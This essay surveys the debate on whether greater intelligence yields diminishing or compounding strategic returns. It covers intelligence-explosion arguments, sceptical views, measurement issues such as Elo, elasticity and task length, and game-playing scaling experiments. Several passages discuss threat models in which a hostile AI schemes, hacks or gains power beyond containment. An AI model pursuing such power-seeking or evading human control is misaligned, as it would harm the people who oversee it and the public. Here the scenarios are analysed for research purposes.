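# Evidence that could settle whether extra intelligence brings diminishing or compounding strategic returns

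## What do the two sides disagree about?

Returns to intelligence are what an agent, whether a person, a firm or an AI system, gains from being better at solving problems. In debates about AI risk, the returns at issue are strategic, meaning the influence, resources or success against rivals that an agent gains from a given increase in intelligence.

Many on both sides expect AI systems to outthink humans at a wide range of tasks, but they disagree about how much power that would bring. People who hold the high-returns view expect intelligence beyond the human level to keep producing large gains in power. People who hold the low-returns view expect such gains to shrink quickly, because they think results are limited by luck, missing data, slow experiments, or uncooperative people rather than by intelligence.

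Both sides use two terms from economics. Returns diminish when each equal increase in an input adds less than the one before. Returns compound when someone reinvests the gains and so makes the next gains larger or faster.

### Three links

People who argue about this subject often conflate three causal links. The first is that resources lead to intelligence, as when a developer spends money on computing power and gets a more capable system. The second is that intelligence leads to success, both against rivals and in the world at large. The third is that success leads to more intelligence, because a winner can spend its gains on hardware and researchers, or because an AI system can help design its successor.

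Returns can diminish at one step of a cycle and still compound over the whole cycle. Suppose a trading firm's AI system gains one point of skill each time the firm multiplies its computing budget by ten. Raising the budget from $1 million to $10 million adds one point, and the next point requires $100 million, so each point costs more than the last. Suppose also that a budget of $1 million earns a profit of $10 million, and the firm puts all its profit into the next year's budget. If each point of skill multiplies profit by 20, yearly profits rise from $10 million to $200 million to almost $10 billion, and growth speeds up. If each point only triples profit, yearly profits are $10 million, $30 million, $51 million and $65 million, and they level off near $82 million. Measuring only how skill rises with computing power would produce the same curve in both cases.

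### Reinvested intelligence

The high-returns view goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people could, setting off an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) asked how large the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are, meaning how much more intelligence an agent gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

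Yudkowsky's illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on its multiplication factor, k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring k to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the size of each return and how soon it can be reinvested. Yudkowsky says he means the reactor only as a simple case to start from, not as an argument by analogy.

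He then describes three scenarios. One is an "intelligence fizzle", which happens if k is below one. The argument is that for most interesting tasks in computer science, a steady rise in performance takes exponentially more computing power. An AI that spends *w* units of work on improving itself gets back only log(*w*), and reinvesting that return adds almost nothing. If *w* is a million, the first return is 13.8 units, and reinvesting those 13.8 units along with the original million raises the next return by only about 0.00001. In this scenario, engineers can build machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of them accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and nobody finds them worth the cost.

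If k is slightly above one, the result is "intelligence combustion". The world economy is already full of clever people who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades without exploding. A single AI would add little to the work of billions of people, so AI would raise the growth rate gradually. Yudkowsky attributes this rough view to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson still predicted very fast growth, with the world economy's doubling time falling to between a month and a year, but in this scenario no single agent gets far ahead of the others.

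Yudkowsky defends the "intelligence explosion" scenario, which requires k to be well above one on short timescales. He argues that mental ability did not become exponentially harder to improve, because evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also argues that humans could never use the gains from farming or science to give themselves larger brains and faster neurons, whereas an AI could buy or steal more hardware and rewrite its own software within days. He concedes that the comparison of species is "incredibly oversimplified". His argument about reinvestment is stronger because it rests on something an AI could do that no human society has done.

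It is unclear how much an AI system can improve by rewriting its own software. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), point to scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate an AI system's performance to computing power, model size or data. If these laws set hard limits on what given hardware can do, a system that only edits its own code will soon run out of improvements and need more machines. Whether gains compound then depends on how much progress comes from better algorithms and how much from hardware.

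### A ceiling on intelligence

François Chollet, who designed the ARC test of abstract reasoning, raises a different doubt, about intelligence itself. In March 2026 he wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He means how efficiently a learner turns experience into models that work in new situations. He sees a limit to this efficiency because a learner can't draw more from its experience than the experience contains. On this view, raising intelligence is like polishing a ball to make it rounder, which makes little difference past some point. Chollet thinks humans are already fairly close to that point.

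The blogger Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* (2026), accepts that a bound exists but argues that it holds only for the kinds of problem that human ancestors faced. People can consider about seven items at once, and notebooks do not raise that limit because they store items without relating them to one another. The shape of a protein depends on the joint interaction of many parts, and biologists worked on predicting it for decades before the AI system AlphaFold succeeded. Towell also cites a theorem that no algorithm is best at all possible problems, but it supports his claim less than he suggests because most possible problems never arise. AlphaFold is stronger evidence, though one case does not show how common such problems are.

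In April, Towell granted Chollet that people still outscored AI systems on ARC. This conceded too much, because leading AI systems have reached roughly human scores on the original version of the test. Chollet can reply that his claim is about how little experience a learner needs, which a high score after vast training does not measure.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Yudkowsky's report, rejects the idea of a ceiling near human level. MIRI's *The Problem* gives physical reasons. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of human brains, but a developer can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Most of these are advantages of speed and size. Chollet accepts that machines will have such advantages, but he counts them separately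 from intelligence and says people can get most of them from external tools.

This difference over definitions matters less for strategic returns than it seems to. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), describes an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs in millions of copies. Even if each copy were no cleverer than a capable person, the system's owner could turn money directly into more mental work, which no employer can do by hiring from a fixed population. Such a system could therefore overwhelm its rivals even if Chollet's bound holds.

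### From intelligence to success

Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls this system a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how quickly it could change the world. He proposes to borrow a method from economics and study the "marginal returns to intelligence", by asking what else each task requires and when a lack of it becomes the limit. An air force, for example, needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, more pilots hardly help.

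He names five limiting factors. Processes in the outside world take time, so cells grow no faster for a cleverer biologist. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their many theories. Some systems are chaotic, so small errors grow exponentially and a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. Laws, habits and the need for other people's consent constrain what anyone can do. Finally, the laws of physics limit what is possible.

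Amodei rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform everything within days and the idea that it would add very little. He also expects the limits on what intelligence can do to loosen with time. For example, a clever agent can invent an experiment that needs no live animals, or speed up the building of a bigger particle accelerator. This is close to the view of Yudkowsky, who observes that a rational agent looks for a way round an obstacle, unlike uranium bricks, which do not push out the rod that damps them. The two disagree about pace. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but expects factors other than intelligence to limit the effect.

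In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, Amodei allowed that the ceiling is extremely high in chess and Go but said that "the real world has a lot of limiters". Contributors to *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, found this overconfident. One argued that people differ widely in ability even though all their brains run on about 20 watts, so returns should start to shrink only far above the human range. Another said that nobody knows what a superintelligence could discover from existing data and laboratories. That uncertainty gives no reason to expect a great deal either.

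Barak and Edelman, both computer scientists, apply the low-returns view to power. They accept that AI will surpass people in engineering, hacking and parts of science, but doubt that it will gain much from long-range strategy. They argue that events involving many people over many years become unpredictable, and that beyond a certain horizon the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise argue that trained forecasters already predict elections almost as well as anyone could with the information available. Barak and Edelman therefore expect an AI engineer to be far more valuable than an AI chief executive. They also see no decisive advantage for a hostile AI with long-term plans against humans who have powerful AI tools of their own.

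A reader's comment under Barak and Edelman's essay makes the good objection that an AI needs to find only one superhuman strategy that works, so the sceptic has to rule out all of them. An AI might also need no elaborate strategy, because it could gain power through the short-term skills that Barak and Edelman concede to it, such as breaking into computers, and adjust its plans as events unfold. To answer this, they have to argue that the defenders' tools will match the attacker's, which is a claim about the balance between attack and defence rather than about foresight.

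In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, Richard Hanania gives two reasons why more intelligence may not help, though he says his confidence is low. The first is that he thinks most problems are either so easy that a modest intelligence can already solve them, like multiplying five by five, or so hard that no intelligence can make progress on them, like forecasting world output in 2250. The second is that an AI that schemed its way upward without a master plan would meet harder opponents at each stage. Fooling a few engineers would not prepare it to take over a state, and the delay would give humans and other AIs time to respond.

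The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, adds that the most powerful people are not the cleverest. He argues that power comes mostly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to work together. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, without any single AI outwitting the world. A reply below his essay points out that thousands of nearly identical copies of one system might cooperate without needing a human leader's authority. If they could, the software itself would provide some of the cooperation that Patel treats as separate from intelligence.

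### Why the answer matters, and why diminishing returns do not settle it

If the high-returns view is right, a system with harmful goals that pulled ahead could defeat every attempt to contain it, so developers would have to get its goals right beforehand. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at over 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near term. If the low-returns view is right, ordinary defences are more valuable. Barak and Edelman recommend secure software, deterrence and AI systems restricted to short-term goals. Hanania worries that talented people are working on the wrong problem. Even on the low-returns view, AI isn't safe, because people can still misuse it for war or repression.

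Evidence of diminishing returns does not settle the matter, though low-returns writers often treat it as if it did. One reason is that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, halving each time, never total more than 2. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink at every step, but their total eventually passes any number, though it takes 12,367 steps to pass 10. An observer who sees only that gains are shrinking cannot tell whether their total has a limit.

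A small edge can also decide a contest. If games are independent, a player who wins 55% of single games against a rival will win a match of 101 games about 84% of the time, and a match of 1,001 games more than 99.9% of the time. Similarly, if two firms start out equal and one grows 1% a month faster than the other, the faster-growing firm will be about eleven times as large after twenty years. The low-returns side can fairly answer that a struggle for power may consist of a few large gambles, and that rivals copy a leader's methods or combine against it.

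The table shows what to expect under each view. The two views differ least on games, because Amodei, for one, already accepts that the ceiling there is very high.

| Area | High-returns view | Low-returns view |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Skill keeps rising far beyond the best humans as computing power grows. | Skill may rise a long way under fixed rules, but it carries over poorly to the world. |
| Contests between AI agents | Stronger models beat weaker ones by wide margins, even in bargaining and alliances. | Luck and the responses of rivals keep the margins small. |
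| Long tasks | The advantage of a better model grows with the length of the task. | The advantage fades as outcomes become harder to predict. |
| Science | Smarter researchers get more from the same data and find ways round slow experiments. | Experiments, data and regulation set the pace, and extra intelligence adds little. |

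## How can returns to intelligence be measured?

Each prediction in the table above concerns the shape of a curve of success plotted against intelligence. Neither quantity has a natural unit, so researchers have to choose a proxy for each, and the choice of proxies can determine whether the curve flattens, runs straight or bends upward.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) uses OpenAI's first scaling laws for language models as an example. On logarithmic axes, a model's prediction error falls in a straight line as computing power grows. In ordinary numbers, halving the error from 6 to 3 took a million times as much computing power. Yet users saw a clear leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and another from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and each new model used about 70 times the computing power of the one before.

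### Elasticity

Economists compare such curves by their elasticity, which is the percentage change in a result for a one percent change in an input. Suppose a result grows as a power of the input:

result = constant × input^a

On a power-law curve, the elasticity equals the exponent a at every point. Returns diminish if a is below one, while doubling the input more than doubles the result if a is above one. Forethought defines accuracy as one divided by the error, which gives accuracy an elasticity of 0.05 with respect to computing power, so doubling computing power raises accuracy by about 3.5%.

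That number covers only the link from resources to intelligence. The effect of resources on profit also depends on the link from intelligence to profit, and the elasticities of the two links multiply. If profit had an elasticity of 30 with respect to accuracy, its elasticity with respect to computing power would be 0.05 × 30, or 1.5, and doubling computing power would multiply profit by about 2.8. Forethought raises the possibility that financial returns work this way but does not estimate the size of the effect.

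Elasticity compares percentage changes, so it makes sense only on a scale with a true zero. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius appears to be a 100% rise, but the same warming in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68, appears to be a 36% rise. Several popular measures of intelligence also lack a true zero.

### Candidates for the input

Computing power is the easiest input to count, but it is a resource rather than a measure of intelligence, and counting it misses improvements in algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, with estimates ranging from no reduction to a fiftyfold one.

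The same researchers built a general capability index, which rates finished systems rather than the resources used to build them. They assumed that a model's benchmark score rises along an S-shaped curve with the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, reaching 50% when the two are equal. They fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Among models that shared a training recipe, capability rose linearly with the logarithm of computing power, by about 0.39 units for each tenfold increase.

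Capability also rose linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Each gain of 0.19 units on the index corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, so steady gains on the index mean exponential growth in task length. Together, the two fits imply that the time horizon increases by about 0.6% for each 1% increase in computing power.

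A single number cannot capture specialised skills. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. The index's scale is also arbitrary. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes a running version, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a "1% rise" in the index is not a meaningful quantity.

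An index can rank every model correctly and still lead to the wrong conclusion about diminishing returns, because these depend on the spacing between models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar capability scale to track AI prices, then dropped six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the answers during training. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998. But under two of Zhu's three statistical treatments, the share of the fall in prices attributed to rising capability roughly halved.

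Human test scores have this weakness too. MHS's *Part IV*, a chapter from the manual of an emotional-intelligence test, explains that standard scores compare people with one another, often using an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A person who scores 130 on such a scale is two standard deviations above average, but this does not mean they have 30% more of the measured ability than an average person. The scale is also of little use for measuring ability far above that of everyone who took the test, which is the range in dispute.

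Returns to intelligence can be measured against money spent, which is what firms and governments decide on and which covers hardware, algorithms and staff at once. But how much AI work a dollar buys depends on how that work is counted. Zhu found that the quality-adjusted price of a token, the fragment of text by which AI companies bill, fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but the data did not establish any fall in the price of a completed task. Emberson and Roodman estimate that the lowest price of reaching a fixed level of performance falls thirteenfold each year. Zhu's data cover too few of the cheapest models to test that estimate. Money also buys lawyers, advertising and goodwill, so a return to spending isn't necessarily a return to intelligence.

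### Elo ratings and win rates

In a contest, the obvious result to measure is how often an agent wins. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, put players on a scale where the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, with a draw worth half a win:

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 10/11, or about 91%. The Bradley-Terry model makes the same prediction from a positive number for each player, called strength:

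A's expected score = A's strength / (A's strength + B's strength)

In a comment on Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares the Bradley–Terry model to a lottery. Each player puts tickets into a hat in proportion to their strength, and a single draw decides the winner. A player's rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of their strength, so a 400-point lead means ten times as many tickets.

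A straight line in Elo against the logarithm of computing power is therefore a power law in strength, as Neumann and Gros (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. If a rating rises by c points for each tenfold increase in computing power, strength grows in proportion to computing power raised to the exponent c/400. Neumann and Gros trained agents on the board games Connect Four and Pentago and found an exponent of 0.55 in both, or 220 points per tenfold increase. In an earlier experiment with the board game Hex, an agent with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of the time, which corresponds to an exponent of one.

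The table applies the exponent of 0.55 to an agent whose opponent's computing power stays fixed.

| Agent's computing power, relative to the opponent's | Elo lead | Relative strength | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 220 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 100 | 440 | 12.6 | 92.6% |
| 1,000 | 660 | 44.7 | 97.8% |
| 10,000 | 880 | 158 | 99.4% |

With each tenfold increase in computing power, the rating rises by equal steps, strength by larger and larger steps, and the expected score by smaller and smaller ones. Writers who argue for low returns can therefore cite the expected-score column, and those who argue for high returns can cite the strength column, while agreeing on the result of every game. But each added unit of computing power raises even strength by less than the one before, because the exponent, 0.55, is below one.

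Real contests may not follow this rule. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989), Jack Hirshleifer noted that economists usually model success in a conflict as depending on the ratio of the two sides' resources, but that it could depend on the difference instead. Under the ratio rule, 1,000 units against 500 give the same odds as 10 against 5, while under the difference rule 1,000 against 995 do, so a five-unit lead is worth the same however large both sides grow. Sung-Ha Hwang, in a working paper for the Santa Fe Institute, warned that switching between these rules can drastically change a conflict model's results, and that researchers had not agreed on which is more realistic.

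### When does a leader's advantage disappear?

On some measures, a poorer developer is bound to catch up. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer whose spending on computing power grows about 3.6-fold a year with one that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms, and their prediction errors fall toward the same floor, so the gap between the errors first widens and then closes. With the paper's main set of numbers, the gap peaks a little over three years after the two start level. With an older scaling law, it peaks after about ten.

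Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, generalised the argument. They consider any smooth measure of performance, P, that never falls as computing power rises. Two developers start with the same computing power, C0. The follower's grows by a factor a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b, where both factors are above one and include gains from hardware and algorithms. P is a converging metric if, for every such a, b and C0, the gap

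P(b^t × C0) − P(a^t × C0)

shrinks to zero as the number of years, t, increases. Otherwise P is a lasting-gap metric, on which the follower never fully catches up. The paper's own words for the two are "meek" and "mighty". A lasting gap may widen forever or stay the same size.

On any measure with an upper limit, the leader's and follower's scores can be proved to converge. The follower's computing power keeps growing, so the follower eventually reaches any level the leader has already passed. If nobody can score more than 100%, the leader has less and less room to improve while the follower's score can still rise. The proof uses no facts about AI. A closing gap on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100% is therefore weak evidence for the low-returns view, because the scale alone could explain it.

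On a measure with no upper limit, a leader's advantage lasts if the measure grows at least as fast as log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. Suppose that two developers each start with one unit of computing power, and that the leader's grows 100-fold a year and the follower's tenfold. After t years, the base-10 logarithms are 2t and t, so the leader's is always twice the follower's. Taking logarithms again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference, log 2. The gap between the developers therefore stays fixed on a measure that grows like log log C, closes on one that grows more slowly, and lasts on one that grows faster. This result assumes that the measure's growth per unit of log log C does not keep switching between speeding up and slowing down.

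Log log C grows very slowly. Each fixed increase requires a developer to square its computing power, C, from 10^10 to 10^20 and then to 10^40. An Elo rating that rises with log C and a task length that rises as a power of C both grow much faster. So for most measures in use, the practical question is whether there is a ceiling.

These results describe the distant future, and a gap can be large in the meantime. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with a follower that repeats the leader's progress on software tasks at about 55% of the speed. With their numbers, which they call stylised, the leader's advantage in success rate on a four-hour task peaks at about 47 percentage points, nearly five years after the two start level, and falls to about 8 points after ten years. The eventual convergence in success rates would not matter to a leader who could turn a five-year advantage into lasting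 control.

### From errors to task length

An apparent ceiling on ability can come from the units used to measure it. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use the same coding agent. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch, a number that can't fall below zero. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, and task length has no obvious limit.

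A short derivation connects the two. Suppose an agent completes each step of a task with probability p, errors are independent, and any error ruins the whole task. The chance of completing n steps is p^n. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and solving for n gives

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that errs on 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and halving the error rate to 0.5% raises that length to about 138. The improvement from 99% to 99.5% accuracy doubles the task length, though it looks negligible on a test of single steps. For small error rates, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so it grows without limit as errors approach zero.

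Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that short tests understate progress. They also tested the formula's assumption that the error rate stays constant. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then had the models look up words and keep a running total of their numbers, which takes almost no knowledge or planning. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models that saw their own earlier mistakes made further mistakes more often. Larger models were still affected by their earlier mistakes, but letting models reason before answering removed the effect.

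On software tasks, by contrast, AI agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, according to an analysis by Gus Hamilton that Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). Ord had proposed a constant failure rate in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, but accepted Hamilton's finding over it. That finding may be compatible with Sinha and colleagues' result, because they repeated one easy step, whereas software tasks vary in difficulty and agents may fail the hard ones early.

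If an agent's failure rate falls during a task, small improvements lengthen the tasks it can complete by more than they would if the rate were constant. On Hamilton's fitted curve, halving the failure rate at every moment roughly triples the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. But the curve also implies that agents are less reliable on short tasks. For an agent that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks, a constant failure rate implies 99% success on tasks of about nine minutes, while Hamilton's curve implies 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute. A rival curve that fits the data slightly better gives a length 20 times Hamilton's figure. The data are therefore least informative about near-perfect reliability, which an agent would need for any plan that a single mistake would expose.

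Hilton instead assumes that the hardest part of a task decides the outcome. Longer tasks are then harder because they are more likely to contain a very hard part. The model treats each attempt as a contest between the agent and the task, with the task's length as its Bradley-Terry strength. This model, too, has no built-in limit on the length of task an agent can manage.

### Rewards that depend on rank

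The theorems of Fogelson and colleagues do not cover rewards that depend only on rank, such as a contract that goes to whichever model scores highest. The theorems treat performance as a function of one developer's computing power, but rank depends on everyone's. Rewards for rank can also jump, because a tiny improvement that moves a firm from second place to first wins it the whole contract. If the better score always wins, the leader can collect every reward even while the scores converge, because it stays slightly ahead.

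Luck weakens this effect. Suppose the difference between two systems' scores varies by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. A system that leads by ten points on average wins almost every time. With an average lead of one point it wins 84% of the time, and with a tenth of a point, only 54%. The leader's chance of winning therefore depends on the size of its average lead relative to this variation. As the lead narrows, the leader keeps its advantage only if the variation shrinks too.

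The choice of opponent matters just as much, because a win rate against a fixed opponent levels off, while one against an improving rival need not. For example, two developers might start level in a game with no ceiling on skill and the exponent of 0.55 from the table above, with the leader's computing power then growing tenfold a year and the follower's threefold. After ten years, both would beat their original system more than 99.7% of the time, so a test against that system would show almost no difference between them. But the leader would win about 99.9% of its games against the follower.

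Strategic questions usually concern rivals. An election or a race to file a patent rewards whoever comes first, and a larger share of influence for one side leaves less for another. Hirshleifer's formulas apply to both cases, because the result can be either a side's chance of winning the whole prize or its share of the prize. Gundlach and colleagues, whose argument otherwise favours convergence, accept that small differences in performance can strongly affect who wins, as in a running race.

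Rank matters less for dangers that begin at a capability threshold. An AI system that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not a better system exists. Fogelson and colleagues expect many developers to reach such thresholds eventually. If so, the leader could gain little further advantage while the risk to everyone grows.

### What counts as evidence of strategic return

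The most common measures of success each leave out something that matters for power.

| Result | Leader's gap over a slower-growing follower | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against a fixed opponent | Closes | How rivals improve and adapt |
| Elo rating | Lasts until play is nearly perfect | What a win is worth |
| Error rate | Closes | How much harm the remaining errors do |
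| Length of task | Lasts if it grows as a power of computing power | Whether anyone is trying to stop the agent |
| Profit | Depends on how revenue grows with computing power | Authority, trust and other power that is not for sale |
| Share of resources | Outside the theorems, because it depends on rivals | Whether the total grows or shrinks |

A measure of strategic return has to record something that agents compete for, such as money, votes or victory, so prediction error doesn't qualify. The agents being compared also need to start with the same resources, information and allies, to isolate the effect of intelligence. Otherwise, when a rich company does well with a better model, nobody can tell whether its success came from the model or from its existing customers.

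The test must leave room for improvement at the top. Epoch AI warns that when scores are close to 0% or 100%, models of very different capability get similar scores. Opponents must also be free to learn, copy and form alliances, as people who expect low returns think they would.

A conclusion about whether returns to intelligence diminish or compound should still hold after a reasonable change of units. If gains shrink when researchers measure errors but grow when they measure task length, the result supports neither view until someone shows which unit matters for power. Dollars or seats in a parliament are safer units when they are what competitors are trying to win. Even then, a single round of competition can reveal only diminishing returns. To detect compounding returns, a test has to run for several rounds and let winners reinvest their gains.

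## Does skill in games keep rising with computing power?

Board games give the clearest measurements of how skill changes with computing power. Their rules never change, and programs can play millions of games against each other. On small boards, programs can also work out perfect play, so researchers know how much improvement is still possible. In most experiments, skill rises steadily with computing power until it reaches a limit. The limit differs from game to game, and only some limits are evidence that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

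### Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board until one connects their own two sides. Jones chose Hex because its difficulty can be adjusted by changing the board size. The models learned through AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind method that needs no human examples. A neural network suggests moves, a search looks ahead and improves on the suggestions, and the network then trains on the resulting games.

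The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones varied the networks' size and training time, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and played them against one another in about 700 million matches. An older program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones used it as the top of the skill scale.

On every board, the best rating for a given amount of computing power stayed flat near random play, climbed by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in computing power, and went flat again at perfect play. Reaching perfect play took about seven times as much computing power for each step up in board size, so the 9×9 board needed almost 120,000 times as much as the 3×3. A 9×9 agent still reached perfect play in under three hours on a single consumer graphics card. If the factor of seven held, the same card would take about ten months on a 13×13 board and almost 100,000 years on a 19×19 board.

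At 500 Elo per tenfold increase in computing power, doubling computing power adds 500 × log10(2), or about 151 Elo. By the Elo formula, that lead gives an expected score of about 70%. Jones gives the figure as roughly two-thirds, which would correspond to 400 Elo per tenfold increase.

A simple model could explain why a Hex agent with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two-thirds of the time. Suppose each player draws one random number per unit of computing power, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time. Jones suggests that a Hex agent may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its computing power, and that the agent that finds the better strategy wins, but allows that the match may be a coincidence.

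In this toy model, where the higher best draw wins, each roughly tenfold increase in draws improves a player's average best draw by less but gives about the same advantage over a rival. If the numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of 9 draws averages 0.9, the best of 99 averages 0.99 and the best of 999 averages 0.999, so the second increase adds a tenth as much as the first. Yet a player with 999 draws beats a player with 99 about 91% of the time, almost exactly as often as a player with 99 beats a player with 9.

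Real Hex agents did slightly better than the toy model. Neumann and Gros calculated from Jones's data that Bradley-Terry strength rises in proportion to computing power raised to an exponent of about 1.3, so doubling computing power more than doubles strength. On that scale, returns in Hex do not diminish until the agent is close to perfect play.

Developers can also spend computing power during a game, by letting the agent search more positions before each move. On the 9×9 board, an agent with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, until it was searching only a single position. Jones had expected that gaining strength through search would take much less computing power than gaining it through training. Jones's explanation is that a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position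 it might meet. A developer trains the system once but runs a search at every move, so training is the better use of computing power for a system that plays often. A rival with a tenth of the training could still play as well in a few important games by searching about 15 times as much.

### Later experiments

Neumann and Gros also examined why playing strength stopped rising in Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, where a program can compute the perfect move, the largest networks came within 10 Elo of perfect play. Strength rose less than half as steeply in both games as in Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but suspected that either the games or the design of the networks was responsible. Measured by playing strength, the same learning method therefore gave increasing returns in Hex and diminishing returns in Connect Four and Pentago.

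Those results are from 2021 and 2022 and concern one method. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested another method on two single-player video games: Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, in which the agent fights enemies and explores dungeons. To get Elo ratings without opponents, they ran every agent on the same 1,024 versions of the game and counted the higher score on each as a win. For each tenfold increase in computing power, ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. These slopes correspond to exponents of 0.60 and 0.56, close to the 0.55 found for Connect Four and Pentago.

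The straight line was less accurate at the largest scale. Zheng and colleagues fitted it to small training runs, then trained agents with 100 times as much computing power as the largest of those runs. In both games the agents ended up about 80 Elo below the forecast. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in computing power added only about 100 points. This cannot be because the agent was nearing perfect play, since it scored just 54% on the benchmark, though that was more than double the previous record. One shortfall in each game is too little evidence to show that the line is bending.

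In Craftax, a smaller network also overtook a larger one for a stretch, given the same computing power. Agents first learned to fight, then largely stopped fighting once they learned to enter the dungeon, which brought more reward. Swapping one skill for another required no extra capacity, so the smaller network gained by training on more gameplay with the same computing power. Zheng and colleagues conclude that there may be no single scaling law for all such environments.

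*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) offers a reason for both the smooth climbs and the exceptions. Zipf's law is best known from language, where the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. Positions in Connect Four and Pentago follow a similar pattern, because every game starts from the same position and then branches. Networks became accurate on common positions first, and larger networks also became accurate on rarer ones. Each increase in size therefore helps with positions that come up less often, which may explain why the benefit of a larger network shrinks in a regular way. When the researchers changed how randomly the agents chose moves, the frequencies of the positions changed, and so did the slope of the skill curve.

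In Checkers and in Oware, a game of capturing seeds, ratings rose with the size of the network and then fell. Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the peak was below perfect play. In both games, players remove pieces until few are left, so many games end in the same few positions. These positions are common in the training data but easy to play. Larger Oware networks became more accurate on them but less accurate on the opening moves, which matter far more. This does not fully explain the fall in ratings, because removing the late positions from training did not solve the problem.

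### Why curves flatten

A rating curve can flatten for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different check.

| Cause | How to check for it | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents have reached perfect play | Compare them with a program that has solved the game | Hex up to 9×9, Connect Four |
| Draws hide differences in skill | Start from unequal positions, or look only at results that favour one side | Chess between strong engines |
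| The method has run out | Try another method with similar computing power | Oware, Checkers |

Only perfect play limits what any intelligence could achieve in the game. The limit is harder to identify in chess because all three causes may be at work at once and nobody has solved the game.

### Chess engines

The Stockfish project, which develops the leading chess engine, reports that games between top engines from balanced openings now almost always end in draws, which narrows the gaps between their ratings. In the project's example, an engine that wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79 has clearly outplayed its opponent, but it scores only 58.5%, a lead of about 60 Elo.

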